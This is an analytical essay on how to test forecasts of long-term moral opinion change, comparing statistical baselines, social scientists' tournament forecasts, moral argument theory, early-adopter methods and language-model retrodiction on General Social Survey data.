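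Retrieving a reformer's view from the period texts isn't necessarily a mistake. Many suffragists had thought about votes for women longer and more carefully than their neighbors, so their view may well be what others would have reached on reflection. But the same archive also contains the writing of eugenicists and prohibitionists, who were just as confident that informed people would join them. A model that chooses well among these minorities, on a list that includes failed causes as well as famous successes, is doing more than repeating whoever wrote about reform.

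A model trained only on period texts could still choose by a shortcut, such as favoring the causes with the most pamphlets. The tester can check for this by counting how much of the training text argues for each cause. A model that moved toward later views even with almost no support for them in the archive would be much more impressive. Around 1785, for example, Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay against punishing sex between men, but it stayed in manuscript until the twentieth century. The essay shows that someone could reach such a conclusion from principles available at the time. A model trained on published text up to 1913 could not have copied the argument from Bentham, though a few other writers had defended similar views in print by then.

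The strongest check would be to remove a group's writings and train the model again. Underwood and colleagues suggested a version of this in their 2025 paper to measure how a group of writers had influenced attitudes to marriage. A tester could train one model on all the available text from before 1913 and another on the same text without the suffragists' writings. If the idealizing prompt still moved the second model toward votes for women, that model would have to be drawing on something else, such as general arguments about liberty or taxation without representation.

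Removing the texts would be difficult because opponents of women's suffrage constantly quoted its supporters, and newspapers reported the supporters' speeches. Yakura and colleagues foresee the same problem with their own proposal to train a model on the 1940s without the Second World War. Nearly every text from the time refers to the war, so they would have to construct the training text instead of filtering it.

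Training twice needn't be expensive if the models are small. Underwood and colleagues trained GPT-1914, a model with 774 million parameters, on books from 1880 to 1914 at an estimated cost of $1,440. It imitates the style of the period well, but its passages are less coherent than those of larger models. If a model this small failed to derive support for women's suffrage from general principles, that might only be because it can't follow an argument.

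## Setting the baseline with simple statistics and social scientists

To judge any forecaster, whether a modern model, a period-trained model or a sociology professor, the tester needs to know how well a rule with no knowledge of society would have done. Four simple forecasts provide this baseline. In the formulas below, T is the year of the last survey before the cutoff date, k is the number of years ahead, and y is the share of people giving a particular answer.

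The no-change forecast is the simplest:

forecast for T+k = y at T

The historical mean averages all n earlier surveys:

forecast for T+k = (y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) / n

Predicting with the average of past values works well for things that fluctuate around a steady level, such as the public's mood, but badly for anything with a trend. The share of Americans who answered "not wrong at all" about same-sex relations averaged 20 percent across 1973, 1980, 1990 and 2010, which would have been 37 points too low as a prediction for 2018.

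A random walk treats every change as an accident that could equally well have gone the other way:

y at T+k = y at T + the sum of k random steps

A random walk has the same best single guess as the no-change forecast, but it also gives a range, which widens with the square root of the number of steps. If opinion typically moves two points between surveys, it will typically be about four points from where it started four surveys later.

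The trend forecast assumes that opinion keeps moving at its past rate c:

logit(y at T+k) = logit(y at T) + c × k, where logit(y) = ln(y / (1 − y))

Strimling and colleagues use the logit scale because a share can't fall below 0 or rise above 100 percent. A straight line through the 1990 and 2010 figures on same-sex relations would reach 100 percent in 2050 and then exceed it, while the same trend on the logit scale reaches 94 percent that year. The same step on the logit scale changes the share most when people are evenly split. Adding 0.1 raises a share of 50 percent to 52.5, but a share of 5 percent only to 5.5.

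The forecast for 2018 takes five lines. The share was about 13 percent in 1990 and 42 percent in 2010.

- logit(0.13) = ln(0.13 / 0.87) = −1.90
- logit(0.42) = ln(0.42 / 0.58) = −0.32
- c = (−0.32 + 1.90) / 20 = 0.079 per year
- logit for 2018 = −0.32 + 0.079 × 8 = 0.31
- share for 2018 = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.31)) = 0.58

The survey found just under 57 percent, so this forecast was off by about one point. The straight line gave 54 percent. But starting the logit-scale trend in 1973 instead of 1990 gives only 51 percent. A tester who picks the starting year after seeing the result can make the baseline look strong or weak, so the tester has to fix the rule for estimating c in advance. Strimling and colleagues fit c to all the earlier surveys.

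### Measuring the error

Mean absolute error is the average size of the misses, ignoring their direction. Mean squared deviation squares each miss before averaging, which gives large misses more weight. Suppose one forecaster misses three questions by 4 points each, and another misses them by 1, 1 and 10. Both have a mean absolute error of 4, but their mean squared deviations are 16 and 34.

Strimling and colleagues used mean squared deviation to compare the no-change and trend forecasts for 2018 on 63 moral questions from the General Social Survey.

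| Forecast made from data up to | No-change forecast | Trend forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 44.9 | 27.8 |
| 2012 | 44.7 | 27.8 |
| 2014 | 22.9 | 18.3 |
| 2016 | 8.6 | 6.5 |

Taking square roots turns these back into percentage points. Eight years ahead, the typical error was 6.7 points when predicting no change and 5.3 when using the trend. Two years ahead, the errors were 2.9 and 2.5, so the trend hardly helped. All four rows have 2018 as their target year, so anything unusual about that year's survey affects all of them.

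Neither measure can compare errors on a percentage with errors on a seven-point scale. For that, forecasters use the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Rob Hyndman and Anne Koehler introduced in 2006:

MASE = mean absolute error of the forecast / average change between neighboring measurements in the past data

The denominator of the MASE is the average error that a no-change forecast would have made one step ahead in the past. If a monthly series used to move by 2 points a month and a forecaster misses by 3 on average, the MASE is 1.5. A value above 1 isn't necessarily a failure, because forecasting one month ahead is easier than forecasting twelve. On a true random walk, even a no-change forecast for each of the next twelve months would have a MASE of about 2.4.

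### Two tournaments for social scientists

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) describes two tournaments in which teams of researchers forecast up to twelve monthly measures of American society. The teams publicly registered their forecasts before most of the outcomes had occurred, which left far less room for leakage than in a backtest.

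For the first tournament, 86 teams received 39 months of data, from January 2017 to March 2020, and submitted 359 sets of forecasts for May 2020 to April 2021. For the second, 120 teams, including some from the first, received data up to September 2020 and submitted 546 sets of forecasts for November 2020 to April 2021. The organisers also gave the first tournament's data to 802 members of the American public.

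Three of the measures came from the wording of Twitter posts: life satisfaction, positive emotion and negative emotion. Support for each of the two main parties came from polls, and polarization was the gap between Republicans' and Democrats' approval of the president. The other six came from Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take tests of bias. For the explicit measures, volunteers report their attitudes directly, such as how warmly they feel toward Black and white Americans. For the implicit measures, the site times how quickly they sort words and faces, on the theory that people are faster when a pairing such as "male" and "career" feels natural to them.

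The three statistical baselines were the historical mean, a random walk and a linear trend. The table shows where the average expert forecast was significantly better.

| Measure | Beat all three baselines, first tournament | Beat all three baselines, second tournament | Beat the public, first tournament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | No | No | Yes |
| Positive emotion | No | No | No |
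| Negative emotion | No | No | No |
| Support for Democrats | No | No | No |
| Support for Republicans | No | No | No |
| Polarization | No | No | Yes |
| Explicit bias, Asian Americans | No | Yes | No |
| Implicit bias, Asian Americans | No | Yes | No |
| Explicit bias, African Americans | No | Yes | No |
| Implicit bias, African Americans | No | Yes | No |
| Explicit gender–career bias | Yes | No | Yes |
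| Implicit gender–career bias | No | Yes | Yes |

The experts beat all three baselines on one of twelve measures in the first tournament and five in the second. Their errors on polarization in the second tournament were about twice those of the linear trend. The evidence that they beat the public is strong only for life satisfaction.

Even the experts' successes may be overstated, because the organisers simulated their baselines in ways that added error. For example, they drew past values at random where they could have used a plain average. According to the study's supplement, an average of the last twelve months would have predicted explicit gender–career bias better than the typical team did, and this was the only measure on which the experts beat the baselines in the first tournament.

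A shift in racial attitudes may explain why teams won on racial bias in the second tournament. Police killed George Floyd in May 2020, and the Forecasting Collaborative speculates that the movement that followed changed those attitudes. Teams in the first tournament forecast more bias against African Americans than the tests later recorded. By the second tournament, teams could see the new level in the data and start from there, whereas the historical mean was still mostly an average of earlier years. A no-change forecast would also have started from the new level, but it wasn't among the three baselines.

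### Which teams did better

In the first tournament, 42 percent of the forecasts relied on intuition or theory alone, and these were no better than the public's. Forecasts that used the historical data, with or without theory, beat the public's. Among the statistical models, simpler ones were more accurate than complex ones, and adding the expected course of the pandemic didn't significantly help.

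Teams also did better if a member had published on the topic or had entered a forecasting tournament before. These effects were small. Strategy and team characteristics together explained about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy, far less than the choice of what to forecast. Teams' confidence in their forecasts was unrelated to their accuracy. Only two of the first tournament's eight winning teams won anything in the second, although teams that did well in the first tended to do somewhat better in the second on eleven of the twelve measures.

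Returning teams could see how their first forecasts had turned out before they revised them. The revised forecasts were more accurate, but no more so than those of new teams who joined in November. The improvement seems to have come from the extra six months of data, not the chance to learn from mistakes.

### Whether the pandemic excuses them

One could object that the worst pandemic in a century is an unfair test of social science, and the pattern of errors gives this some support. In the first tournament, the experts' forecasts were less accurate for the first six months than for the more distant last six, with an average MASE of 3.16 against 2.59. Many measures had jumped when the pandemic arrived and then drifted back toward normal, which brought them closer to the forecasts.

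The Forecasting Collaborative replies that it chose the measures because psychologists had theories about how disease and isolation would affect them, so the pandemic was a good time to test whether those theories were useful for prediction. It accepts that social scientists might do better in ordinary times. Its other explanations would apply in any year: researchers learn to explain past data rather than predict new data, effects found in the laboratory may be smaller outside it, and theories about individuals may not scale up to whole societies.

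A companion study makes the excuse less convincing. In spring 2020, Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists’ Judgments*, asked 717 scientists, mostly psychologists, whether various outcomes would rise or fall in the United States. For the ten outcomes that could be checked after six months, the scientists were right 50.5 percent of the time, and a sample of 394 ordinary Americans did about as well. For the five that could be checked after a year, the scientists were right 35.1 percent of the time.

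In the autumn, Hutcherson and colleagues asked another 270 scientists how the same ten things had changed over the past six months. The scientists were right 51.9 percent of the time. Unforeseeable events can't explain their errors, because they were judging changes that had already happened.

These percentages are less precise than you would expect from the number of scientists, because the scientists tended to make the same mistakes. For instance, 89 percent correctly expected more depression after six months, while only 13 percent got the direction right for life satisfaction. A different set of ten outcomes might therefore have given a noticeably different average. The scientists averaged 47 percent on the four outcomes closest to moral opinion, which were traditionalism, individualism, trust in other people and concern about climate change.

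### Comparisons with language models

More recent tests have compared language models with human forecasters or trivial guesses, though on other questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports results from ForecastBench, an ongoing test of forecasts about real-world events. By October 2025 the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.101, compared with 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. Models had also overtaken the general public, which had ranked just behind the superforecasters a year earlier. GPT-4.5 is now an old model, so newer ones may have closed the gap.

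In the 2020 tournament, social scientists mostly did no better than the public. This doesn't show that a current model would beat them, because forecasting a monthly series requires getting the size and timing of each movement right, not just estimating how likely an event is.

In *SocietyBench*, Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026) test predictions that are closer to social change. They built timelines of five real events from news and social media, keeping public opinion separate from the facts, and asked six leading models to predict what would happen next at 125 points in the timelines. They replaced every name and shifted every date to stop the models from recognising the events. The best model scored 75.0 out of 100, where a trivial forecast scores 50. The models can evidently predict something about how a public controversy unfolds, but this differs from predicting a slow change in moral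 opinion.

### From one year to several decades

None of the twelve measures in the tournaments is a moral judgment. The two explicit measures of racial bias come closest because they record attitudes toward groups of people. Party support is a political preference, and polarization is a gap between two groups' preferences. The explicit gender–career measure records a stereotype, which someone can hold without approving of it, and the implicit measures record reaction times. The three Twitter measures are about well-being, not attitudes.

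The short horizon matters even more. Acceptance of same-sex relations was among the fastest-moving attitudes in the country between 2010 and 2018, yet it rose by only about 1.8 points a year, less than the sampling error of a typical poll. Over one year, even a forecaster who understood moral change perfectly would have struggled to beat a no-change forecast on a question like that. Over twenty years, a steady trend adds up while sampling error stays the same size. The tournaments are therefore weak evidence that experts can't forecast moral change over decades, but they are a good reason to ask for a track record before trusting anyone's theory of society.

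A longer horizon also makes the trend forecast harder to beat on most questions, as the results from Strimling and colleagues show, but the forecast fails badly when the trend changes. The share was 11 percent in 1973 and 13 percent in 1990. Someone forecasting 2018 from those figures would have got 17 percent from the logit trend and 13 percent by assuming no change, but the actual share was 57 percent. The earlier percentages gave no sign of a rise that large, so predicting it would have required other information, perhaps about the arguments on each side.

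## Predicting direction from moral arguments and from early-adopting places

The arguments on each side of an issue, and the places where opinion has already moved, might show where opinion is heading before the survey percentages do.

### How moral argument theory works

Kimmo Eriksson and Pontus Strimling, two researchers in Sweden, proposed moral argument theory in 2015. It tries to explain why opinion on moral issues mostly moves in a liberal direction, and why it moves faster on some issues than on others. The theory borrows a classification from psychology. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty concern what happens to individuals, while arguments about loyalty, authority and purity concern the bonds and ideals of a group. Strimling and colleagues set out four assumptions:

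- People come across arguments for different moral opinions in daily life, from the media or from each other.
- Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty matter to both liberals and conservatives, but the other kinds matter only to conservatives.
- People agree on which kinds of argument can support which opinion, even when they disagree about the opinion.
- People are more likely to change their minds when they hear a kind of argument that matters to them.

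Supporters of same-sex marriage mostly appeal to fairness and liberty, while opponents mostly appeal to purity and authority. Liberals respond mainly to arguments from fairness and liberty, so liberal opponents are more likely to change their minds than liberal supporters. Conservatives respond to both sides' arguments, so at first about as many switch in one direction as in the other. As more liberals come to support same-sex marriage, conservatives hear the case for it more often, and more of them come to support it too.

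Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, turn this into a model, which simplifies to two equations:

change among liberals = k × [m(1 − L) − (1 − a)(1 − m)L]

change among conservatives = k × (m − C)

L and C are the shares of liberals and conservatives who hold the opinion with the better arguments, and m is its share of the whole population. The size of the opinion's advantage in arguments is a, which runs from 0 to 1, and k measures how often hearing an argument changes someone's mind. Suppose half the population is liberal, both groups are evenly split, a is 0.5 and k is 0.1. In the first round, 2.5 percent of liberals switch to the advantaged opinion and 1.25 percent switch away from it, so it gains 1.25 points among them. Conservatives don't move. By the second round, 50.6 percent of the population holds the opinion, and its share among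 conservatives rises by 0.06 points.

If this continues long enough, everyone ends up with the advantaged opinion. The model can't produce a lasting reversal unless the arguments change.

Jansson and Strimling's *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (2025) provides the most direct evidence for the assumptions about persuasion. The study gave 375 Americans short arguments on nine issues, including military spending, health care and same-sex marriage. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*, arguments about care and fairness persuaded both liberals and conservatives, while arguments about loyalty, authority and tradition persuaded only conservatives. Earlier experiments had given mixed results, according to the 2025 study by Strimling and colleagues. An experiment like this also can't show that persuasion causes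 a whole country's opinions to change over decades.

### Measuring argument advantage

An opinion's argument advantage is how much better people can justify it than the opposite opinion by appealing to harm, fairness and liberty. To measure it, the researchers ask participants a survey question, such as whether they favor the death penalty for murder. Participants then see a list with one argument of each kind, for example "someone is denied his or her rights" for fairness, and tick every argument that supports their own answer. Finally, they tick the arguments they expect someone on the other side to choose.

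*How does political discussion frequency impact political moral opinions* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2022) gives an example of one participant's score. It counts violence and emotional harm separately, so there are four relevant kinds of argument. If the participant thinks fairness and emotional harm support "yes" and liberty supports "no", the score for "yes" is 2/4 − 1/4 = 0.25. The argument advantage is the average score over roughly a hundred participants. It could range from −1 to 1, but across 27 questions from the American National Election Studies, another long-running survey, it ranged only from −0.24 to 0.28.

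The forecast uses the same logit scale as the trend forecast, but replaces each issue's own past rate of change with

c = α + β × argument advantage

To find α and β, Strimling and colleagues plotted each issue's past trend against its argument advantage and fitted a straight line. With data up to 2018, they got α = 0.00 and β = 0.24.

They never say whether c is the change per year or per survey, with surveys two years apart, which makes a large difference to the forecast. Judging by one long trend, it is probably the change per survey. *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war* (Eriksson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2023) reports that support for removing a book in favor of homosexuality from the public library fell from 40 percent in 1974 to 14 percent in 2018. On the logit scale, it fell by 0.032 a year, or 0.064 every two years. The argument advantage of removing the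 book is about −0.36 when calculated from harm and fairness arguments, so the formula gives c = 0.24 × (−0.36) = −0.086, which is much closer to the two-year change than to the yearly one.

A forecaster in 1990 would have been working at a time when 13 percent of Americans said same-sex relations were "not wrong at all." The view that such relations are not always wrong has an argument advantage of about 0.27.

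- c = 0.24 × 0.27 = 0.065 per survey
- 1990 to 2018 is 28 years, or 14 two-year steps
- logit for 2018 = −1.90 + 14 × 0.065 = −0.99
- share for 2018 = 27 percent

That is better than the 13 percent from assuming no change and the 17 percent from extending the trend, but it is 30 points below the actual figure. The calculation also uses values of β and the argument advantage that nobody had in 1990.

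### The backtest to 2018

Strimling and colleagues tested the argument advantage forecast on the same 63 GSS questions as their no-change and trend forecasts for 2018. Using data up to 2010, the argument advantage forecast had a mean squared deviation of 19.9, compared with 44.9 for no change and 27.8 for the trend. The table gives all the results as typical errors in percentage points, and its last row shows the later test on 2021.

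| Data up to | Year forecast | Argument advantage | No change | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2018 | 4.5 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 2012 | 2018 | 5.0 | 6.7 | 5.3 |
| 2014 | 2018 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 2016 | 2018 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 2018 | 2021 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.4 |

Using argument advantage to predict opinion eight years ahead reduced the typical error by about 2.2 points compared with predicting no change, and by 0.8 points compared with extending the trend. It did no better than extending the trend for predictions two years ahead.

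Some of the argument forecast's gain over the trend forecast may have nothing to do with arguments. A trend estimated from one question's past answers includes a lot of sampling error. The argument forecast averages much of that error away because it pools the trends of 63 questions to estimate just two numbers. A fairer comparison, which Strimling and colleagues didn't include, would use a trend forecast that pulls each question's rate partway toward the average of all the questions. That would also reduce the error, but without using any information about arguments.

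### The test on 2021

Strimling and colleagues also published forecasts for 102 questions before the next survey's results came out, and said in advance how they would score them. The pandemic delayed the survey from 2020 to 2021, so they lengthened the forecasts from two years to three. They also corrected an error in the values of α and β, and say the correction shifted all the predictions slightly.

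The 2021 survey included 60 of the questions. The mean squared deviation was 29.7 for argument advantage, 32.7 for no change and 29.7 for the trend. The theory met the criterion set in advance, which was to beat the no-change forecast. But its typical error was only about a quarter of a point smaller than that forecast's, and it tied with the trend. The survey's move online probably added error to all three forecasts.

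The argument forecast got the direction of change right on 68 percent of the 60 questions, compared with 60 percent for the trend, a difference of about five questions. The questions covered only 21 themes, several of which shared the same news events.

A tougher comparison would be with a rule of always betting on the liberal side. In their 2022 study of political discussion, Eriksson and colleagues found that the opinion with the argument advantage was also the more liberal one on 90 of 108 issues, so the two methods would make the same prediction most of the time. In Hout's data, always betting on the liberal side was right on about 69 percent of the questions with a political lean, even within the same generations. That figure covers different questions and a much longer period, but it makes 68 percent look less impressive. If argument advantage improves on the liberal rule, it is more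 likely to do so by predicting which opinions will change quickly. Eriksson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 between argument advantage and rate of change in the 27 election-survey questions, and in their 2023 paper they found one of 0.79 across 35 policies in the GSS.

The largest misses in 2021 were on questions about whether someone who wants the military to run the country should be free to speak, teach or have a book in the library. On these questions, predictions from argument advantage had a typical error of 12.7 points, worse than the 11.3 points from predicting no change. Strimling and colleagues attribute this to the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, which happened while the survey was under way. They attribute misses on questions about race and the police to the protests after George Floyd's murder. When they removed the 14 questions connected with these events,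 the theory's typical error fell to 4.0 points, against 4.3 for the trend and 4.6 for no change, and it predicted 76 percent of directions correctly.

The explanation is reasonable, but they chose these exclusions after seeing the results. Every period has unforeseen events, and a forecaster in 2018 could not have known which questions to leave out. The case for the theory would be stronger if the effects of such events faded in later surveys, as the theory predicts, and opinion returned to the forecast path.

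Publicity for the model overstated its results. In the Institute for Futures Studies' *The triumph of secular individualism*, Strimling says the model "did considerably better than all known methods for predicting opinion change", but it had tied with extending the trend, which is one of the oldest methods.

### What happened after 2021

Strimling and colleagues expected the advantage over the trend forecast to become detectable from 2022 onward. They don't seem to have published a comparison with the 2022 or 2024 survey. An undated Swedish policy brief from the Institute for Futures Studies cites only the 2021 result. (The brief also warns that the model isn't suited to opinions on subjects such as economics or technology.)

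We can make a rough check on same-sex relations using the values from the 1990 example, starting from the 57 percent who answered "not wrong at all" in 2018. Strimling and colleagues merge the answers into two groups, so their forecasts for this question will differ somewhat.

| Year | Forecast from argument advantage | No change from 2018 | GSS result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 59 | 57 | 62 |
| 2022 | 60 | 57 | 61 |
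| 2024 | 62 | 57 | 55 |

The forecast did well in 2022 but missed by seven points in 2024, when assuming no change would have missed by only two. One question can't refute a theory of long-term trends, but the theory doesn't explain the fall, because the arguments for accepting same-sex relations presumably didn't get worse between 2022 and 2024. If acceptance is still below its 2018 level in 2030, that will be a serious problem for the theory on the issue it seemed to explain best.

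### Raters who knew how the debate went

The backtest to 2018 uses information from after its cutoff date. The survey answers stop at the cutoff, but the argument advantages come from people who rated the arguments around 2020. By then, Americans had heard two decades of public debate presenting same-sex marriage as a question of equal rights. If the spread of an opinion makes people more likely to see the fairness arguments for it, the scores partly reflect the change they are supposed to predict.

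The researchers' best defense is that the ratings hardly depend on who gives them. In *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions*, Vartanova, Eriksson and colleagues (2021) had 568 Americans rate 98 GSS questions and compared the scores from different groups, using a measure on which 1 means identical. Liberals and conservatives agreed at 0.93, close to the limit of about 0.94 set by sampling error alone. Younger and older people also agreed almost perfectly. Comparisons between the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil ranged from 0.85 to 0.92.

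Agreement was lower between people who held an opinion and people who rejected it. In the United States it was 0.82 out of a possible 0.85, but in Brazil it was only 0.53 out of a possible 0.72. So at least in the United States, raters don't simply assign the good arguments to their own side.

But all these raters lived at the same time. A 70-year-old in 2020 had heard the same recent debates as a 25-year-old, so their agreement doesn't show what raters would have said in 1975. Strimling and colleagues say in their 2025 study that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay stable over time. They cite the steadiness of opinion trends as indirect support, but using the trends this way assumes the theory is right about what causes them.

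Earlier raters would probably have answered somewhat differently. The American Psychiatric Association classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a rater in 1970 could sincerely have ticked arguments about harm against it. The same problem arises with the rejected causes. Prohibitionists argued that drink led men to beat their wives and ruin their families, which is an argument about harm, while their opponents could appeal to liberty. Supporters of eugenics called it humane. Raters in 1915 might well have given both causes an argument advantage, and the theory would then have predicted continued growth in support for them.

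To find out, researchers would need ratings from the period. Readers who don't know the study's purpose could list the arguments each side used in old newspapers and legislative debates. A language model trained on text from the period could also complete sentences such as "The strongest reason for forbidding the sale of liquor is", though its answers would reflect published writing more than ordinary conversation. If period ratings gave Prohibition a clear disadvantage, the theory would have passed a much harder test than any so far.

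The 2021 test doesn't have this problem, because the researchers collected the ratings before the results existed. Argument advantage failed to beat the trend in that test. Leakage could explain why the theory did better in the backtest, but so could the backtest's longer horizon, since argument advantage also tied with the trend when forecasting 2018 from 2016. Scoring a forecast eight or ten years after it was made would help separate these explanations, and the published predictions run to 2030.

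### Ninety-four societies

In 2025, Strimling and colleagues extended the theory to 33 moral issues in 94 societies. They took opinion data from the World Values Survey, the European Values Study and the International Social Survey Programme, and had 965 people in the United States and Greece rate the arguments. They then compared each issue's argument advantage with the average rate at which opinion on it had changed.

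The two analyses planned in advance gave correlations of 0.87 for ten issues in 50 societies and 0.54 for 15 issues in 14 societies. Using all the data gave 0.63. These figures are imprecise because they rest on so few issues, and the 0.54 is compatible with values from 0.04 to 0.83. Opinion tended to move away from the side with the advantage in arguments about loyalty, authority and purity (a correlation of −0.65).

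These are strong results for such a simple theory, but the study isn't a backtest. It has no cutoff date, and it compares recent ratings with changes that had already happened.

Despite the correlations, opinion moved in the opposite direction to the prediction on 11 of the 33 issues, according to the study's estimates from all the data. It moved in the predicted direction on 19, and on the other three either the argument advantage or the change was about zero. Most of the misses were small, and the biggest successes were on homosexuality, divorce, marriage and the roles of men and women.

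The clearest failure was on whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Arguments about harm, fairness and liberty strongly favored equal rights, with an advantage of 0.47, but support fell. Strimling and colleagues suggest that the theory leaves out changes in the world, such as rising immigration and the worries that came with it. That may be true, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide in advance on which issues events will outweigh the arguments.

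Another failed prediction, from the institute's 2022 announcement, was that acceptance of physically punishing children would soon be marginal in the United States and elsewhere. In the 35 countries with data, the belief that parents can be justified in beating their children instead became slightly more common, even though the moral arguments were against it.

### Following the leaders

Early adopters offer a different kind of evidence. If one place tends to go through the same changes as another some years later, the leader's past is a forecast of the follower's future:

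follower's share in year t = leader's share in year (t − lag)

Suppose 30 percent of people in one country accepted divorce in 2010, and a neighboring country had reached 30 percent in 1995. The first country lags by 15 years, so if acceptance in the neighbor was 50 percent in 2005, the forecast for the first country in 2020 is 50 percent. Unlike a trend forecast, this method can predict that change will speed up, level off or reverse, as long as it has already done so in the leading place.

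In April 2009, the statistician Nate Silver made a similar, well-known forecast in *Will Iowans Uphold Gay Marriage?*, on the website FiveThirtyEight. Silver used the results of 30 state votes on constitutional bans on same-sex marriage. The model predicted a state's vote from the year, the share of residents who said religion was important in their daily lives, and the share who were white evangelicals. Support for bans was falling by a little under two points a year. In effect, the model put every state on the same path, with the more religious ones further behind. It predicted that almost half the states would vote against a ban by 2012, and that Mississippi would be the last to do so, in 2024.

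The first result contradicted Silver's model, which placed Maine among the states whose voters would already reject a ban on same-sex marriage in 2009. That November, 53 percent of Maine's voters repealed the state's new same-sex marriage law. In May 2012, 61 percent of voters in North Carolina approved a ban. That November, Minnesota rejected one, and voters in Maine, Maryland and Washington approved same-sex marriage. Silver was right about the general direction but about three years too early on Maine.

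We can't tell from those votes whether nearly half the states would have rejected a ban by 2012. The four states that sided with same-sex couples that November also voted for Barack Obama, so they are a poor guide to the rest. The Supreme Court's 2015 decision then made such bans unenforceable, and most of the forecast's later dates, including Mississippi's, were never tested by a vote. The forecast's rate of change was about right for the country as a whole. Rosenfeld's figures, using only the original GSS wording, show support for same-sex marriage rising by 1.67 points a year.

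### Whether other countries follow the same path

The 2025 study of 94 societies gives some support to the idea of a shared path. Strimling and colleagues split the societies at random into two equal groups and compared how fast opinion on each issue had changed in each. Opinion tended to change quickly on the same issues in both groups, with a correlation between 0.57 and 0.95 in every one of 300 random splits. Eriksson had earlier found that trends in the United States and Britain were "practically identical", in the words of Mälardalen University's *Mathematical models show that we are moving towards a more liberal world*.

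This supports early-adopter forecasting less than it appears to. Averaging over dozens of societies hides those that departed from the overall trend, and a forecast is usually about one country. The comparisons also cover roughly the same years in both groups, so they show that places changed together but not that one changed first. To test prediction, a researcher would have to compare change in the leading countries before a cutoff date with change in the others after it.

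Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024). They analyzed World Values Survey data from 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that the countries' values had moved further apart. The gap grew most on tolerance and self-expression, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, but countries in the same region became more alike.

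Both findings can be true, because places can move in the same direction at different speeds. The 2025 study found that societies that cared more about harm and fairness, relative to loyalty, authority and purity, moved faster toward the side with the better arguments. If those societies were already ahead, the gap between them and the others would grow.

The gap can grow even when both places move at the same speed on the logit scale. Suppose a leader starts at 30 percent and a follower at 5. After each has moved 1.5 units, they are at 66 and 19 percent, so the gap has grown from 25 points to 47. After another 2.5 units, they are at 96 and 74 percent, and the gap has shrunk to 22. Forty years of divergence could therefore be the first half of a shared path, or it could mean that many countries aren't following at all. We can't tell which from the gap alone, and the difference matters a great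 deal for a forecast of, say, opinion in Indonesia in 2060.

On current evidence, early adopters seem more useful for predicting the direction of change than its timing. Jackson and Medvedev's finding about regions suggests that a neighboring country that changed a little earlier is a better guide than the world's most liberal country.

### Choosing leaders, and places that copy each other

Leaders are easy to pick once we know who followed them, but being first does not show whether a place's policy will win lasting acceptance. The Netherlands looks like a leader on same-sex marriage because it was the first country to legalize it, in 2001, and dozens of others did so later. Indiana was also the first state to adopt compulsory sterilization, in 1907. A forecaster in 1927, who had seen other states copy Indiana and the Supreme Court approve, could have concluded that the rest of the country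 would soon follow, yet we now remember Indiana's law as an embarrassment.

A tester should therefore choose the leaders by a rule that uses only information from before the cutoff, such as taking the five countries with the highest acceptance at that date. The tester also has to fix the lag in advance and report every pairing of leader and follower, including those in which the follower never moved. Some of the five will still rank high partly because of sampling error, so averaging several surveys is safer. To pass the test, the forecast should be more accurate than one that extends the follower's own trend.

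Researchers call the remaining difficulty Galton's problem. In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in about 350 societies, and argued that customs which often appeared together must be connected. Francis Galton objected that some of the societies might have copied their customs from a common source, so they weren't separate pieces of evidence.

Copying helps the forecaster because it is one reason later places follow early adopters, but it also makes a record of success look stronger than it is. Suppose a forecaster in 2001 had predicted that ten countries would come to accept same-sex marriage, and all ten did. If those countries had watched the same films, belonged to the same international organizations and borrowed each other's legal arguments, the ten correct predictions might amount to only two or three independent ones. Similarly, adding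 more societies to the 94 makes the average rate of change on each issue more precise, but if the societies influence each other, it adds much less evidence about why opinion moved.

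## What language models have achieved on opinion trends

Language models learn from text that includes old survey results, the arguments in moral disputes and news from countries where opinion changed early. In principle, they could combine these sources to forecast better than any single method. Several studies have tested them on survey data, but most of the good results come from a task easier than forecasting.

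Retrodiction means filling a gap in a known series, while forecasting means going past its end. The share of Americans answering "not wrong at all" about same-sex relations was 57 percent in 2018 and 61 percent in 2022. A straight line between the two gives 60 percent for 2021, within two points of the survey's result. Extending the same line to 2024 gives 63 percent, which is eight points too high.

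### Filling gaps in the General Social Survey

Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, trained a model on 68,846 people's answers to 3,699 GSS questions from 1972 to 2021, with each answer reduced to one of two options, such as agree or disagree. The language model Alpaca-7B turns the wording of each question into a list of numbers, so that questions with similar meanings get similar lists. Kim and Lee left Alpaca unchanged and trained a smaller network on top of it, which also learned a list of numbers for each respondent and each survey year. The network uses these lists to compute the probability that a given person would agree in a given year. A weighted average of these probabilities over all respondents gives the predicted share of the country that would agree.

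To test retrodiction, Kim and Lee repeatedly hid about a tenth of the combinations of question and year and had the model predict the missing answers. In a harder test, they hid every year's answers to a tenth of the questions.

| Test | AUC | Predicted shares within 5 points of the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Retrodiction | 0.862 | 73.6% |
| Questions never asked | 0.701 | 17.5% |

AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher probability of agreeing to a random person who agreed than to a random person who didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.701, but for unasked questions, only about a third of its predictions of the share who agreed were within ten percentage points of the actual figure. This matters for predicting opinion on moral issues that nobody has polled yet.

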